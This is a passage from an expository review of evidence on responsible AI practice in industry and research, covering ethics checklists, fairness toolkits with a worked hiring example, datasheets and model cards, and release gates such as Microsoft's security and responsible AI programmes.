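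In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own work. Three had already used it on real projects. One participant loved an item about who gains or loses power because of a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it. Nobody had planned for the work of turning such an item into a task with an owner and a deadline. Participants generally expected the product or project manager to adapt the list, but several didn't know who should judge whether an item was complete or who could decide not to go ahead with a project.

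Adapting a checklist can be useful in itself. One data science manager, whose team had used a different ethics checklist, said the team usually discussed it in a meeting at the start of a project. When someone later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could refer back to its agreement that it needed the information to measure whether the model affected groups differently. A company could reasonably write one short list centrally and have each team spend an hour turning it into tasks. But teams that can change any item can also delete inconvenient ones, so someone outside the team should see what was removed.

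Both studies rely on what practitioners said in interviews and workshops. Neither compares products built with the checklist to products built without it.

### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Conferences have produced much more data, because thousands of researchers have to fill in the same form. Code sharing is at least observable, and other engineers may build on the code researchers release, although a research paper is not a product.

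In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a programme to make results easier to reproduce, meaning that others could repeat an experiment with the same data and code and get similar results. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe its three parts. Authors had to complete a checklist that covered, for example, whether they had described their model clearly and reported error bars. Under a new policy, the conference expected but did not require code with most accepted papers that presented a new algorithm. Volunteers tried to reproduce published results.

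The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The checklist may have contributed, but the code policy is a more obvious cause because it was a direct request for code. Sharing code was also becoming more common elsewhere. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in 2019 under a policy that strongly encouraged authors to submit code. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

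About 40% of authors said on the checklist that they had provided code when they first submitted their paper, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. The remaining answers were not necessarily false, because some reviewers may have missed the code. Still, a company that relies on a checklist should expect some of the answers to be wrong.

Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes language models, adopted a similar checklist in 2020. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) compared 10,405 completed forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021 with other researchers' manual check of 50 papers from 2018. Reporting rose for 8 of the 10 items covered by both, though this probably overstates the improvement because the later figures are authors' own claims. Reporting rates then stayed almost flat from one conference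 to the next, and only 46% of submissions claimed to link to code, with no sign of an increase. The checklist seems to have improved reporting modestly at first and little after that.

A later version of the checklist, for NLP conferences, added questions on ethics and social impact. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the forms for 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a major NLP conference. Authors complied more with the questions about reproducibility than with those about ethics. In the main part of the conference, 53% dismissed the question on whether they had discussed potential risks of their work. When authors had to explain a "no" answer, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. At least one contradiction appeared in 15.5% of the forms, such as authors saying they had used no datasets or other materials and then answering "yes"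 to having documented them.

Jinnath and Zhao judge these authors harshly, perhaps too harshly in places. Ten words can be a good explanation, and a paper on a mathematical property of a model may have few social risks to discuss. The contradictions are harder to excuse, though software could prevent them by hiding questions that don't apply. Some "yes" answers were also weak. Authors who said they had discussed risks sometimes referred to a section that covered only technical limitations.

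The penalties may explain part of this. According to the NeurIPS instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), the conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, while reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several. Authors therefore have a stronger reason to complete the form than to think about their answers. Timing may be another reason, since an author who fills in the form at submission can still add a paragraph on risks or a link to code but has usually finished the experiments.

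### Signs of box-ticking

A company can look for the same problems in its own records without a research project. For example, it can check whether teams complete forms after the work by comparing the date on each form with the date of the decision the form was meant to inform, such as the choice of training data. In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, this check would have caught the team that filled in its responsible AI templates afterwards to show clients.

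Identical answers across projects are another sign that teams are filling in a checklist without much thought. Two teams that use the same model may have good reason to give the same answer about its training data. They have less reason to give the same answer about who could be harmed if one is building a game and the other a tool for sorting job applications. At the NLP conferences, papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but papers with a "yes" to every item were accepted less often than expected from this trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked everything just to get through the form.

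The most serious sign that a checklist isn't working is that no item ever stops a release. If 50 teams complete a 20-item list in a year and all 1,000 answers are "yes", the items are probably too vague to fail or people are afraid to answer "no", though the teams may be excellent. The company can find out by picking ten completed lists at random and having someone from outside those teams repeat the tests. It should also count how many releases were delayed or changed because of a "no", and how many went ahead on a signed exception. If nearly every "no" ends in an exception, the list hardly affects releases, even though people are answering honestly.

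Compliance with requirements can improve over time. One participant in the study by Madaio, Stark and colleagues remembered when teams would ship products that failed the company's accessibility checks, which cover whether disabled people can use a product. Later, the participant said, such a failure would "definitely block shipping".

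## Fairness toolkits and model documentation

A team that has to report a model's error rate for each accent group can calculate it with a fairness toolkit. Two of the best known are AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which IBM developed, and Fairlearn, which came from Microsoft. Teams can record the results in a model card, which states what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. A datasheet documents a dataset, including where the data came from and whom it covers.

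Engineers may use a toolkit and find no problem, or find a problem and still release the model unchanged. Most research on toolkits and model documentation covers whether engineers use them and, less often, whether engineers find problems with them.

### One model and four metrics

Suppose a company uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview. The numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
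|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Applicants selected | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 | 6 |

An engineer gives the toolkit each applicant's group, the model's decision and whether the applicant was in fact qualified. The engineer also specifies which groups to compare and which decision is the favourable one, then picks one or more metrics. AIF360 has about 70, according to Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*. Four common ones give these results:

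| Metric | What it measures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 9% |

Group B's selection rate is 0.6 times group A's. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators use for hiring, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination, so the model appears to have a problem by this metric. It has none by the second metric, because a qualified person has an 80% chance of selection in either group. Researchers call equal selection rates "demographic parity" and equal true positive rates "equal opportunity". A stricter standard, "equalised odds", also requires equal false positive rates. The model fails it because an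 unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

The metrics conflict because half of group A is qualified but only 30% of group B is. If the engineer achieved equalised odds by raising group B's false positive rate to 20%, the model would select 24 qualified and 14 unqualified people from group B, and the ratio would still be only 0.76. To reach a ratio of 1 without selecting fewer people from group A, the company would have to interview 20 more people from group B, and at most 6 of them could be qualified.

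The engineer therefore has to choose a metric based on how the company established who was qualified. If it used a fair test of the work, equal opportunity is a reasonable standard. If it used old ratings from managers who undervalued people in group B, the true figure may be more than 30, and the true positive rate would leave out the qualified people those managers overlooked. Selection rates would be more informative in that case because they don't depend on the ratings. A toolkit can't determine which situation the company is in. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), IBM's paper on its toolkit, acknowledges that the toolkit's metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations".

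### Adjusting the model

Engineers who decide that a difference is unacceptable can adjust the training data, the training process or the finished model's decisions.

Reweighing, one method for adjusting the data, gives some examples more influence than others. Suppose the engineer trains the next model on the same 200 applicants, of whom 80, or 40%, are qualified. If qualification were unrelated to group, each group of 100 would have 40 qualified people. Group A has 50, so each of them gets a weight of 40/50 = 0.8. Group B has 30, so each gets 40/30 = 1.33. The unqualified applicants get weights of 60/50 = 1.2 in group A and 60/70 = 0.86 in group B. In the weighted data, 40% of each group is qualified, so a model trained on it is less likely to score applicants lower for being in group B.

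Reweighing tends to bring the selection rates closer together, which helps if the engineer chose demographic parity for good reasons. An engineer who chose equal opportunity had no gap to close, and reweighing might create one.

During training, engineers can penalise the model for relying on group membership. They have to choose the size of the penalty. In one credit-scoring project that Das and colleagues examined, the developer tried eight values between 1 and 150. After training, engineers can change some of the model's decisions, which is useful if they bought the model from another company and can't retrain it. One way is to set a different cut-off score for each group. *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is direct discrimination, so a team should get legal advice before trying it on job applicants.

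*Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hort and colleagues, which found that these adjustments were ineffective in a significant number of cases and often reduced accuracy. A team can therefore change a model before release without making it fairer, so engineers should measure the model again after any adjustment.

### Early misuse and later routine use

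Before 2022, few practitioners knew of these toolkits, and in many studies participants first saw one when a researcher showed it to them. Deng and colleagues found that studies since 2023 more often describe people who already use toolkits at work. Differences in who took part may explain some of this change, since at least one later study interviewed AI fairness specialists.

Misuse has continued alongside the growth. Deng and colleagues report that interviews by Lee and Singh in 2021, and by several other teams up to 2025, found that practitioners who wanted to use a toolkit often did not understand how its metrics differed. For example, they were confused by the difference between equal opportunity and disparate impact, which compares selection rates. In the example above, the choice between these two metrics determines whether the model passes.

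In a 2022 study that Deng also led, some participants tried to reduce bias by removing or ignoring the column that recorded a person's sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other information, such as a gap in employment or the name of a school. A team that deletes the column can also no longer check whether the model treats men and women differently.

Balayn and colleagues looked more closely at how people use toolkits. They gave 30 practitioners a dataset and asked them to think aloud while investigating whether a hospital could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Twenty had used Fairlearn or AIF360 before. The other ten had no practical experience of measuring fairness, so they did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one of the two, and then did a similar task for an insurance company.

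The tutorial visibly changed how the ten newcomers approached fairness. In the first task, they did not readily consider it. In the second, they discussed whether their models might treat groups unfairly, compared metrics and suggested remedies. However, no one did the second task without a tutorial, so the study can't separate the toolkit's effect from that of an hour or more of questions about harm. Some participants credited the conversation more than the software.

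Twelve of the 30 ran every available metric without considering what each one meant, and declared a model satisfactory once certain metrics reached certain values. They included 6 of the 10 newcomers, 4 of the 9 people with some experience and 2 of the 11 most experienced. Someone working this way on the hiring model above would find two metrics equal and two unequal, and could call the model either fair or unfair.

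Deng and colleagues say these participants tried to "falsely justify" a model's fairness with the metrics they had picked. The original paper is milder, describing the metrics as "often arbitrarily picked", which suggests confusion more than a search for a flattering number. The difference matters for training because explaining the metrics could help a confused engineer but would do little to stop one who wants to hide a problem.

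How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. Ten participants had discussed it with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines, and all ten chose metrics to suit the case. Among those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code, half looked at all of them without thinking about what they meant. One participant whose course had used real cases identified several harms in the hospital task. Four others had taken machine learning ethics courses that introduced toolkits, and they considered no harms during the interview. These numbers are small, and people who seek out such discussions may be more thoughtful anyway. Still, teachers could easily ask students to defend one metric for one product before showing them how to compute seventy metrics.

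The toolkits had no apparent effect on whether participants thought about other harms, such as whether a hospital should use the model at all. This is a reasonable limit for software, but a company shouldn't count a toolkit report as a full ethical review.

Generative models have made it harder to choose a fairness metric. A hiring model gives one of two answers, which engineers can count, but a chatbot can produce an almost unlimited variety of text, and it may be unclear which groups a given answer affects. In interview studies from 2023 and 2024 reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners struggled to say what a fair output would be.

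### What public code shows

Code repositories can be used to check what practitioners say in interviews. In March 2025 Das and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for projects that used any of 13 Python fairness toolkits. The search returned 1,885 candidates. The researchers then analysed the code and found that 204 of these projects called the toolkit's functions.

The other 1,681 included projects that mentioned a toolkit only in a comment, loaded one but never used it, or used unrelated software with the same name, so they were not all abandoned attempts. The researchers also excluded projects on real-world problems if they had only one contributor.

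Of the 204 projects, 144 (71%) were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials and comparisons of methods. The other 60 (29%) dealt with a specific problem, such as credit approval or restaurant inspections. Some of these 60 probably never influenced a real decision. For example, the project on the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police is in a repository whose name looks like a university module code.

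Only 10 of the 60 used a ready-made metric for comparing groups, such as the difference in selection rates. The other 50 used general measures, such as accuracy or the number of false positives. Developers can compare these across groups themselves, so some of the 50 may have tested fairness properly. None of the 60 used the toolkits' metrics for smaller subgroups, which can reveal that a model treats women and older people well on average but older women badly.

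The number of fairness projects has grown over time, which fits the interview evidence. But Das and colleagues caution that they had no baseline, and machine learning projects of every kind have multiplied, so fairness projects may not make up a larger share of the total than before.

Finding only 60 projects on all of GitHub doesn't disprove the interview reports of routine use, because most companies keep their product code private. Many have built their own fairness tools, which a search for 13 public ones would miss. A team could also use AIF360 without naming it in their own code, because it is included in KServe, a system for running models in live products. But interviews can overstate use, since someone can honestly say "we use Fairlearn" when a colleague tried it once. The public code suggests that much of the visible activity is people learning the tools.

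Both kinds of evidence show the same difficulties. Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 bug reports, questions and comments that users and developers posted about the toolkits. Besides having trouble with installation, people struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation, which method to use and how to check the result.

Some toolkits may also be out of date. Of the 62 open-source machine learning fairness tools that Mim and colleagues identified, only 32% had any code changes in the year before the researchers checked in 2024. A finished tool may need few changes, but the software it works with keeps changing. The practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study named compatibility and regular maintenance among their reasons for choosing a toolkit. A trainer should check both before building a course around a toolkit.

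### An experiment with datasheets

The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where even a simple component is sold with a document describing its characteristics and test results. Engineers often train models on data that somebody else collected, and they can learn things from a datasheet that they would not discover by looking at the data, such as whether the people in it agreed to take part.

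In the doctoral thesis *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. The 23 participants, about a third of them students, each received a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras and then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They also got 171 photographs of faces, described as a sample of the training data. Boyd had chosen the photographs so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, which could make a system less accurate for women and for people who aren't white.

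Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It stated that the data came from a source whose users were mostly white and male. It also said that the people photographed had not necessarily consented to publication, but did not label this an ethical issue. Everyone spent about 25 minutes planning how to approach the problem while thinking aloud. Boyd did not mention ethics until the last question of the interview that followed.

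| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

In the datasheet group, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of the others. The groups were small, so a gap at least this big would turn up in about a fifth of such experiments even if datasheets had no effect.

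Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, which gives some further support. One highlighted the answer about consent and asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" The other three of the seven were looking at the brief or the photographs, so they might have noticed the issue anyway. The one person who never raised an issue had a datasheet but did not read it.

All 12 people without a datasheet eventually raised an issue, five of them only after Boyd asked directly. Like the developers who stored passwords securely only when told to, many of these engineers could recognise the problem but needed a prompt. A direct question in a design review might therefore work as well as a datasheet and take less work. But it could not supply facts that only the people who collected the data know.

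Participants who noticed an issue did not all judge it the same way. One without a datasheet asked whether saving a $500 ring was worth risking an innocent shopper's life by having the police called on them. Another, who had a datasheet, thought missing a thief would cost more than a false alarm and was willing to accept more false alarms. The mere existence of the datasheet also seems to have slightly reassured one participant about how the data had been used. A well-presented document could give a careless reader too much reassurance.

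Some conditions in the experiment favoured datasheets. Boyd wrote a candid one, whereas a company describing its own data might leave out the sentence about white men. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. This applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but engineers might raise fewer issues about race and policing at another time.

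### Model cards at work

Companies often lacked model documentation before 2022. In one field study that Deng and colleagues cite, a team had kept poor records of how it chose its input variables and metrics, and coworkers then had trouble interpreting its results. More recent studies describe wider use of model cards and datasheets, and some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation. Such a target gives people time and a reason to write the documents, though they will write for length or number if managers judge the documents that way.

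A useful card for the hiring model would report the results for all four metrics and the number of people in each group. It would state that the team chose equal opportunity as its standard, who made that choice and why, and how the company established who was qualified. It would also name the groups that nobody tested. A card that said only "We evaluated the model for fairness" would also complete the fairness section, so counting completed sections is a poor way to judge documentation. A better check is to give the card to an engineer from another team and ask which applicants the model is likely to misclassify.

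Model cards also go out of date. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies found it hard to maintain documentation while models changed quickly, and it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for it. If a team retrains its model every day, a handwritten card may be wrong by the next day. Software can update the numbers, but someone still has to read them and decide whether the model remains suitable for its purpose.

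Boyd's result doesn't transfer directly to model cards. An engineer reads a datasheet before training, when it is still easy to look for better data. A team usually completes a model card when the model is already built and colleagues are waiting for it. By then the team has more reason to describe a flaw than to fix it, though the card may help customers avoid misusing the model.

### Whether anyone changed the model

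None of these studies shows that a toolkit or document led a company to change a model before release. Balayn and colleagues and Boyd set practice tasks that ended before there was anything to release. Das and colleagues come closest, because some of the code they examined measures a bias, applies a correction and measures again. In the police project, the developer changed the dataset by reweighing it and then recalculated the metrics. Developers in other projects changed the model. The code doesn't show that anyone put the results into use.

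A company can find out from its own records whether fairness testing changes the models it releases. Suppose it releases 40 models in a year and engineers run a toolkit on 30 of them. In 12, they find a difference between groups that exceeds the company's limit. They adjust 5 of those models before release, which brings 3 within the limit. The company could truthfully report that it tested 75% of its models for fairness, although testing had brought only 3 of the 12 within the limit. To calculate these figures, it needs to keep each model's first test results as well as its last. Many teams would otherwise overwrite the first results, and a fixed model would look the same as one that never had a problem.

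Engineers may have had a good reason to ship some of the seven models unadjusted, such as a metric that didn't suit the product. In other cases, they may have wanted to delay the release but failed to persuade anyone. An engineer who finds a ratio of 0.6 can easily look up how to reweight the data, but toolkits offer much less advice on how to persuade a product manager to wait. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), which examined 27 AI ethics toolkits, found that they mostly treat ethics as technical work for individual practitioners, even while calling for a wider range of people to take part. The toolkits also fail to address how organisations and their politics affect the work.

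## Who can delay or change a release

How often engineers lose the argument for delaying a release matters to anyone paying for training, because better training might not help them win.

In Deng and colleagues' review of 161 papers, more than 120 found that practitioners, including those assigned to responsible AI, often lacked the expertise or training to do responsible AI work well. More than 120 found that companies gave this work less priority than building and launching AI systems. At least 81 papers must therefore report both problems, so most papers that reported one also reported the other.

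These counts don't show which problem prevents more fixes. Each paper counts once, whether it is based on 12 interviews or a survey of 1,000 people. About 80% of the studies had participants from the United States, and only nine had participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells AI systems and has its own release reviews. These five have useful knowledge of the work but also an interest in how it looks, though the review's conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

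### The argument that training aims at the wrong level

For the 2026 conference paper *Who Governs the Builders?*, Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also described safeguards they wanted to add but felt unable to, because their employers rewarded speed and raising concerns could harm their careers. Vlasceanu calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and concludes that "training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference."

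In terms of the earlier worked example, Vlasceanu claims that engineers already notice most flaws and that managers seldom act on them. Similarly, Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists "power to act" among four common barriers in the literature.

Widder and colleagues' interviews suggest that an engineer's chances of getting a change made depend on how much of the business the concern calls into question. Employers may welcome a bug report because they want the software to work as intended. Objecting to a feature is harder because a manager or client asked for it. One interviewee's manager wanted a workplace app to show where people were at all times, though most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning off tracking whenever someone left the site. The manager agreed that the company should not monitor people's comings and goings, but wouldn't approve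 the change because it was too much work. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, objected to payday lending. He saw no point in telling the founders, since they could only satisfy him by closing the company.

Some engineers did change the outcome. A machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying people from their faces would lead to surveillance and bias. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it and proposed an easier project, software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. They agreed. Another engineer thought a rushed update to hospital software would put patients at risk. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not do it, and management reconsidered the update.

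A course could teach the first engineer's tactic of giving managers a reason they already cared about. It could do much less to prepare people for the second engineer's tactic, which requires being able to risk a job. Interviewees gave dependants, medical conditions and work visas as reasons for keeping quiet. Resigning did not always stop the work. In one case the company hired someone else, although in another the client cancelled the project.

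### Specialists who also lose arguments

People hired to work on responsible AI are a useful test of Vlasceanu's argument. They generally know more about the subject than other engineers, so if lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, they should succeed more often in delaying or changing releases.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. These specialists found product teams mostly agreeable until a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money needed to collect better data or run a fairness test. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would let an ethical issue get in the way of a launch. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships specialists relied on, and one intern had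 three bosses in three months.

Some specialists made more progress by avoiding the word "ethics". One rarely said "fairness" either, and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This works when a flaw also makes the product worse for many customers, but is less likely to work when the people harmed are few or aren't customers.

The 26 practitioners in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* came from 19 organisations, and 14 of them worked on the subject alone. They said their employers mostly acted under outside pressure, especially from the media. Some practitioners used this pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed.

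Responsibility for ethics also differs by job. For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries. Managers and requirements analysts (who work out what a system should do) more often built ethics guidelines into the development process and led risk assessments. Developers more often checked a model's outputs or its performance for different groups. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the person who finds a difference in error rates often has to convince someone else that it matters.

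### Lack of knowledge or lack of power

People may exaggerate how powerless they are, because blaming a manager is more comfortable than admitting they never checked. *Excuses, Excuses* discusses the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a product that each can place the responsibility elsewhere. But it also finds evidence that AI developers feel responsible for more than their formal role. Still, about three-quarters of the developers in the survey IT Brew reported said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, which would be surprising if managers were the only obstacle to ethical products.

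A bigger problem is that Widder and colleagues sought out engineers with ethical concerns. They were therefore bound to find many whose concerns had been blocked and very few who were unaware of ethical problems, even if unaware engineers are more common.

In other studies, people had some power and did not use it. The developers in *The ethical agency of AI developers* often overlooked ethical decisions they could influence. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that such issues "rarely surface", although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He had far more authority than most engineers, but apparently didn't see the problem. It is also hard to blame managers for the misuse of fairness toolkits described earlier, since many participants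 chose metrics badly in practice tasks with no launch date.

The two explanations predict different things:

| | If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle | If lack of power is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that become public | They surprise the team | Someone inside knew before the release |
| Flaws engineers can fix alone | Many remain until engineers get training | Few remain, even without training |
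| Results of a good course | Engineers fix more flaws | Engineers report more flaws, but few more get fixed |
| Specialists' recommendations | Product teams usually adopt them | Product teams drop them when they delay a launch |
| Results of giving reviewers more authority | Few releases change | Many more releases change |

The first and fourth rows favour lack of power as the explanation. In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), 26 people who worked on AI ethics in US industry described their attempts to influence products. Several who worked on generative AI at different companies said that some problems that dominated the news after a release had been known internally but not prioritised. They also had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them.

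The second row supports lack of knowledge, or at least of attention, as the explanation. In the password experiments described earlier, developers left out basic protection, although nobody had forbidden it. Nobody seems to have tested the third and fifth rows directly with AI products.

Each explanation is probably right about a different kind of flaw. Knowing about a problem may be enough when an engineer can fix it in an afternoon, but somebody else decides whether to make a fix that would delay a launch or remove a feature customers want. Vlasceanu's conclusion is persuasive for the second kind of flaw but too broad for the first. Baldwin and colleagues also found that familiarity with AI ethics principles varied more within roles than between them, so people with similar jobs can differ a lot in what they know, which leaves room for training.

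A company that teaches fairness to 200 engineers could also teach it to the director who approves their launches, because the director's ignorance may do the most harm.

A company can use past failures to estimate roughly how much training in spotting flaws could help. Suppose 20 serious flaws came to light after release, and written records show that nobody had noticed 11 of them beforehand, engineers had noticed 3 but said nothing, and managers had overruled warnings about the other 6. Such training could have helped with at most 11. Messages and test results from before the release are better evidence than memory, because people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw a problem coming. But if people discussed a flaw without recording it, the company could wrongly count it as unnoticed.

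### Release gates and sign-off

A release gate is a check that a team must pass before a release. Sign-off is a named person's approval at that point. A gate can help an engineer who has a concern, because the product team has to come to a reviewer whose job already includes asking awkward questions.

Ahlawat and colleagues describe how such gates develop. The reviews were optional at first, and one specialist remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. The reviews later became compulsory, with support from the company's leaders. At companies with mature processes, teams went through several checkpoints, often alongside their privacy, security and accessibility reviews. They supplied risk assessments and test results, and specific people approved each stage. Senior leaders sometimes read these documents closely and questioned data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers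 required the most important changes before release and allowed others to wait.

Because product teams expected the review, they had to think about possible harms beforehand. Most of the benefit of such a review may come from this earlier thinking, but it is difficult to measure because review records don't include bad ideas that teams had already dropped.

A release gate doesn't necessarily give the reviewer the final decision. At a company with well-defined release procedures, an applied scientist joined a major launch to help reduce its harms. The instructions were that the team had three months before shipping, and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, reviewers of a generative AI product wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs to prevent misuse. The product team refused to limit a feature it was excited to sell, but accepted more cautious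 recommendations for other parts of the system.

Late reviews also encourage superficial fixes. With a public demonstration approaching, one company introduced a company-wide list of blocked terms, which broke some of its other systems. Earlier reviews would leave time for better solutions, such as collecting new data. Some of the specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when they reviewed a product at the idea stage, but teams often came to them after training the model.

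Participants at a workshop described in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* recommended that people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, be able to veto a system, and that no other consideration be able to override the veto. This would allow a serious concern to stop a release, but it would also let one cautious reviewer block a useful product without bearing any of the consequences of the delay. Some of the specialists Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did not want that authority. They thought product managers should make the final decision, because a model also has to be useful and affordable.

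A workable compromise is to let reviewers stop a release unless a senior executive overrules them in writing. The company should also tell the reviewers what it decided. Many of the specialists in *Minimum Viable Ethics* knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, which makes it hard to learn whether a review did any good.

### Microsoft's security programme

Software security has a longer record of release gates than AI ethics. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told employees in a memo that when they had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". Microsoft then paused work on Windows while thousands of its engineers took security training and searched the code for flaws.

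Two years later the company began requiring a set of practices called the Security Development Lifecycle for most of its products. Engineers take regular security training. During design, they work out how someone might attack the product. While writing code, they use approved tools and avoid functions that often cause security flaws. Before release, a security adviser checks whether the team has met the requirements. If it hasn't, and the two can't agree on a compromise, the team has to fix the problem or ask senior executives to decide.

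Microsoft counted 66 publicly disclosed security flaws in Windows Vista during its first year, 45% fewer than the 119 in the first year of Windows XP, which came out before the programme began. This measure is much closer to what customers care about than a test score, because it counts flaws in a released product.

The comparison still has weaknesses. The number of disclosed flaws depends on how many people look for them, and the two versions came out more than five years apart. Microsoft also introduced training, tools, design reviews and the final check together, so the figures are better evidence for the whole package than for any part of it, and they can't show how much the final check contributed. A company that copied only the training would leave out everything that required engineers to use it.

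AI ethics may be a harder case than security. Attackers and outside researchers search constantly for security flaws, and customers blame the supplier when they find one. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell that the model makes more mistakes about people like them. A company therefore has to look for such flaws itself and has less reason to count them.

### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

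The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in June 2022, requires teams to assess an AI system's possible effects on people early in development and to meet specific goals on matters such as fairness and human oversight. Sensitive uses, such as those that could affect someone's legal position or cause injury, go to a central office for further review.

The clearest visible result was that Microsoft withdrew features already on sale. Alongside the new standard, it said it would stop offering software that claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces or to estimate attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had a year to stop using it. The company also began requiring customers to apply for access to facial recognition. It kept some of the withdrawn capabilities for an app that describes the world to blind people,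 so it was judging uses as well as the technology.

Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition was a change to a product, which few of the programmes in the research can demonstrate. But one prominent decision doesn't show how often the standard changes an ordinary release, and Microsoft might have withdrawn the feature anyway, because scientists had criticised emotion recognition for years. A better measure would be the share of reviews that led to a change, with examples of what changed.

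The people behind a standard can also lose their jobs. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) notes that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams. The company defended the decision by saying it had moved people from the central team into product groups. That could be an improvement, since a colleague on the product team may hear about a problem months before a central reviewer would. But the person who raises a concern may then report to the manager who wants to launch.

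### Documentation as a performance target

Companies can also give a concern more weight by including it in the targets that affect people's pay and promotion. The volunteers described in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* had trouble fitting their responsible AI work into their performance reviews, while product teams had targets such as revenue or monthly users. One specialist interviewed by Ali and colleagues was advised early on that it would change everything if the chief executive made ethics or fairness one of the company's main metrics.

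Documentation is the easiest part of this work to turn into a target. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, the documentation targets mentioned earlier kept practitioners documenting despite the labour involved. This is worthwhile because poor records make other checks harder. Specialists in *Minimum Viable Ethics* came across models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left.

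However, earning credit for writing a document gives people no extra reason to act on it. An engineer could meet the target by accurately recording that a model fails for older users, and then release the model anyway. Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies worried that documentation was becoming an exercise in compliance.

A target for fixing problems would be closer to the goal but harder to write. When specialists showed engineers how to measure fairness, some engineers immediately asked what score they needed, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer. A target based on the share of serious findings a team fixes would also give the team a reason to look for fewer problems or to call them minor. The company could reduce this temptation by having someone outside the team decide which findings are serious. Some specialists agreed on shared targets with product teams,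 which at least gave both groups a reason to care about the same result.

### Ethics review as a condition of funding

Stanford University reviews some research projects at the start. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with a grant programme for AI research. Researchers can't receive money from a participating programme until they complete the review. They write a statement about how their project could harm society and what they will do to reduce the risk. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask them to think further or improve their safeguards.

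University ethics boards normally consider risks to the people who take part in a study. If a project pays volunteers to record their voices, a board might approve it without asking whether others could use the resulting software to impersonate people. The Stanford review covers this kind of risk to people outside the study.

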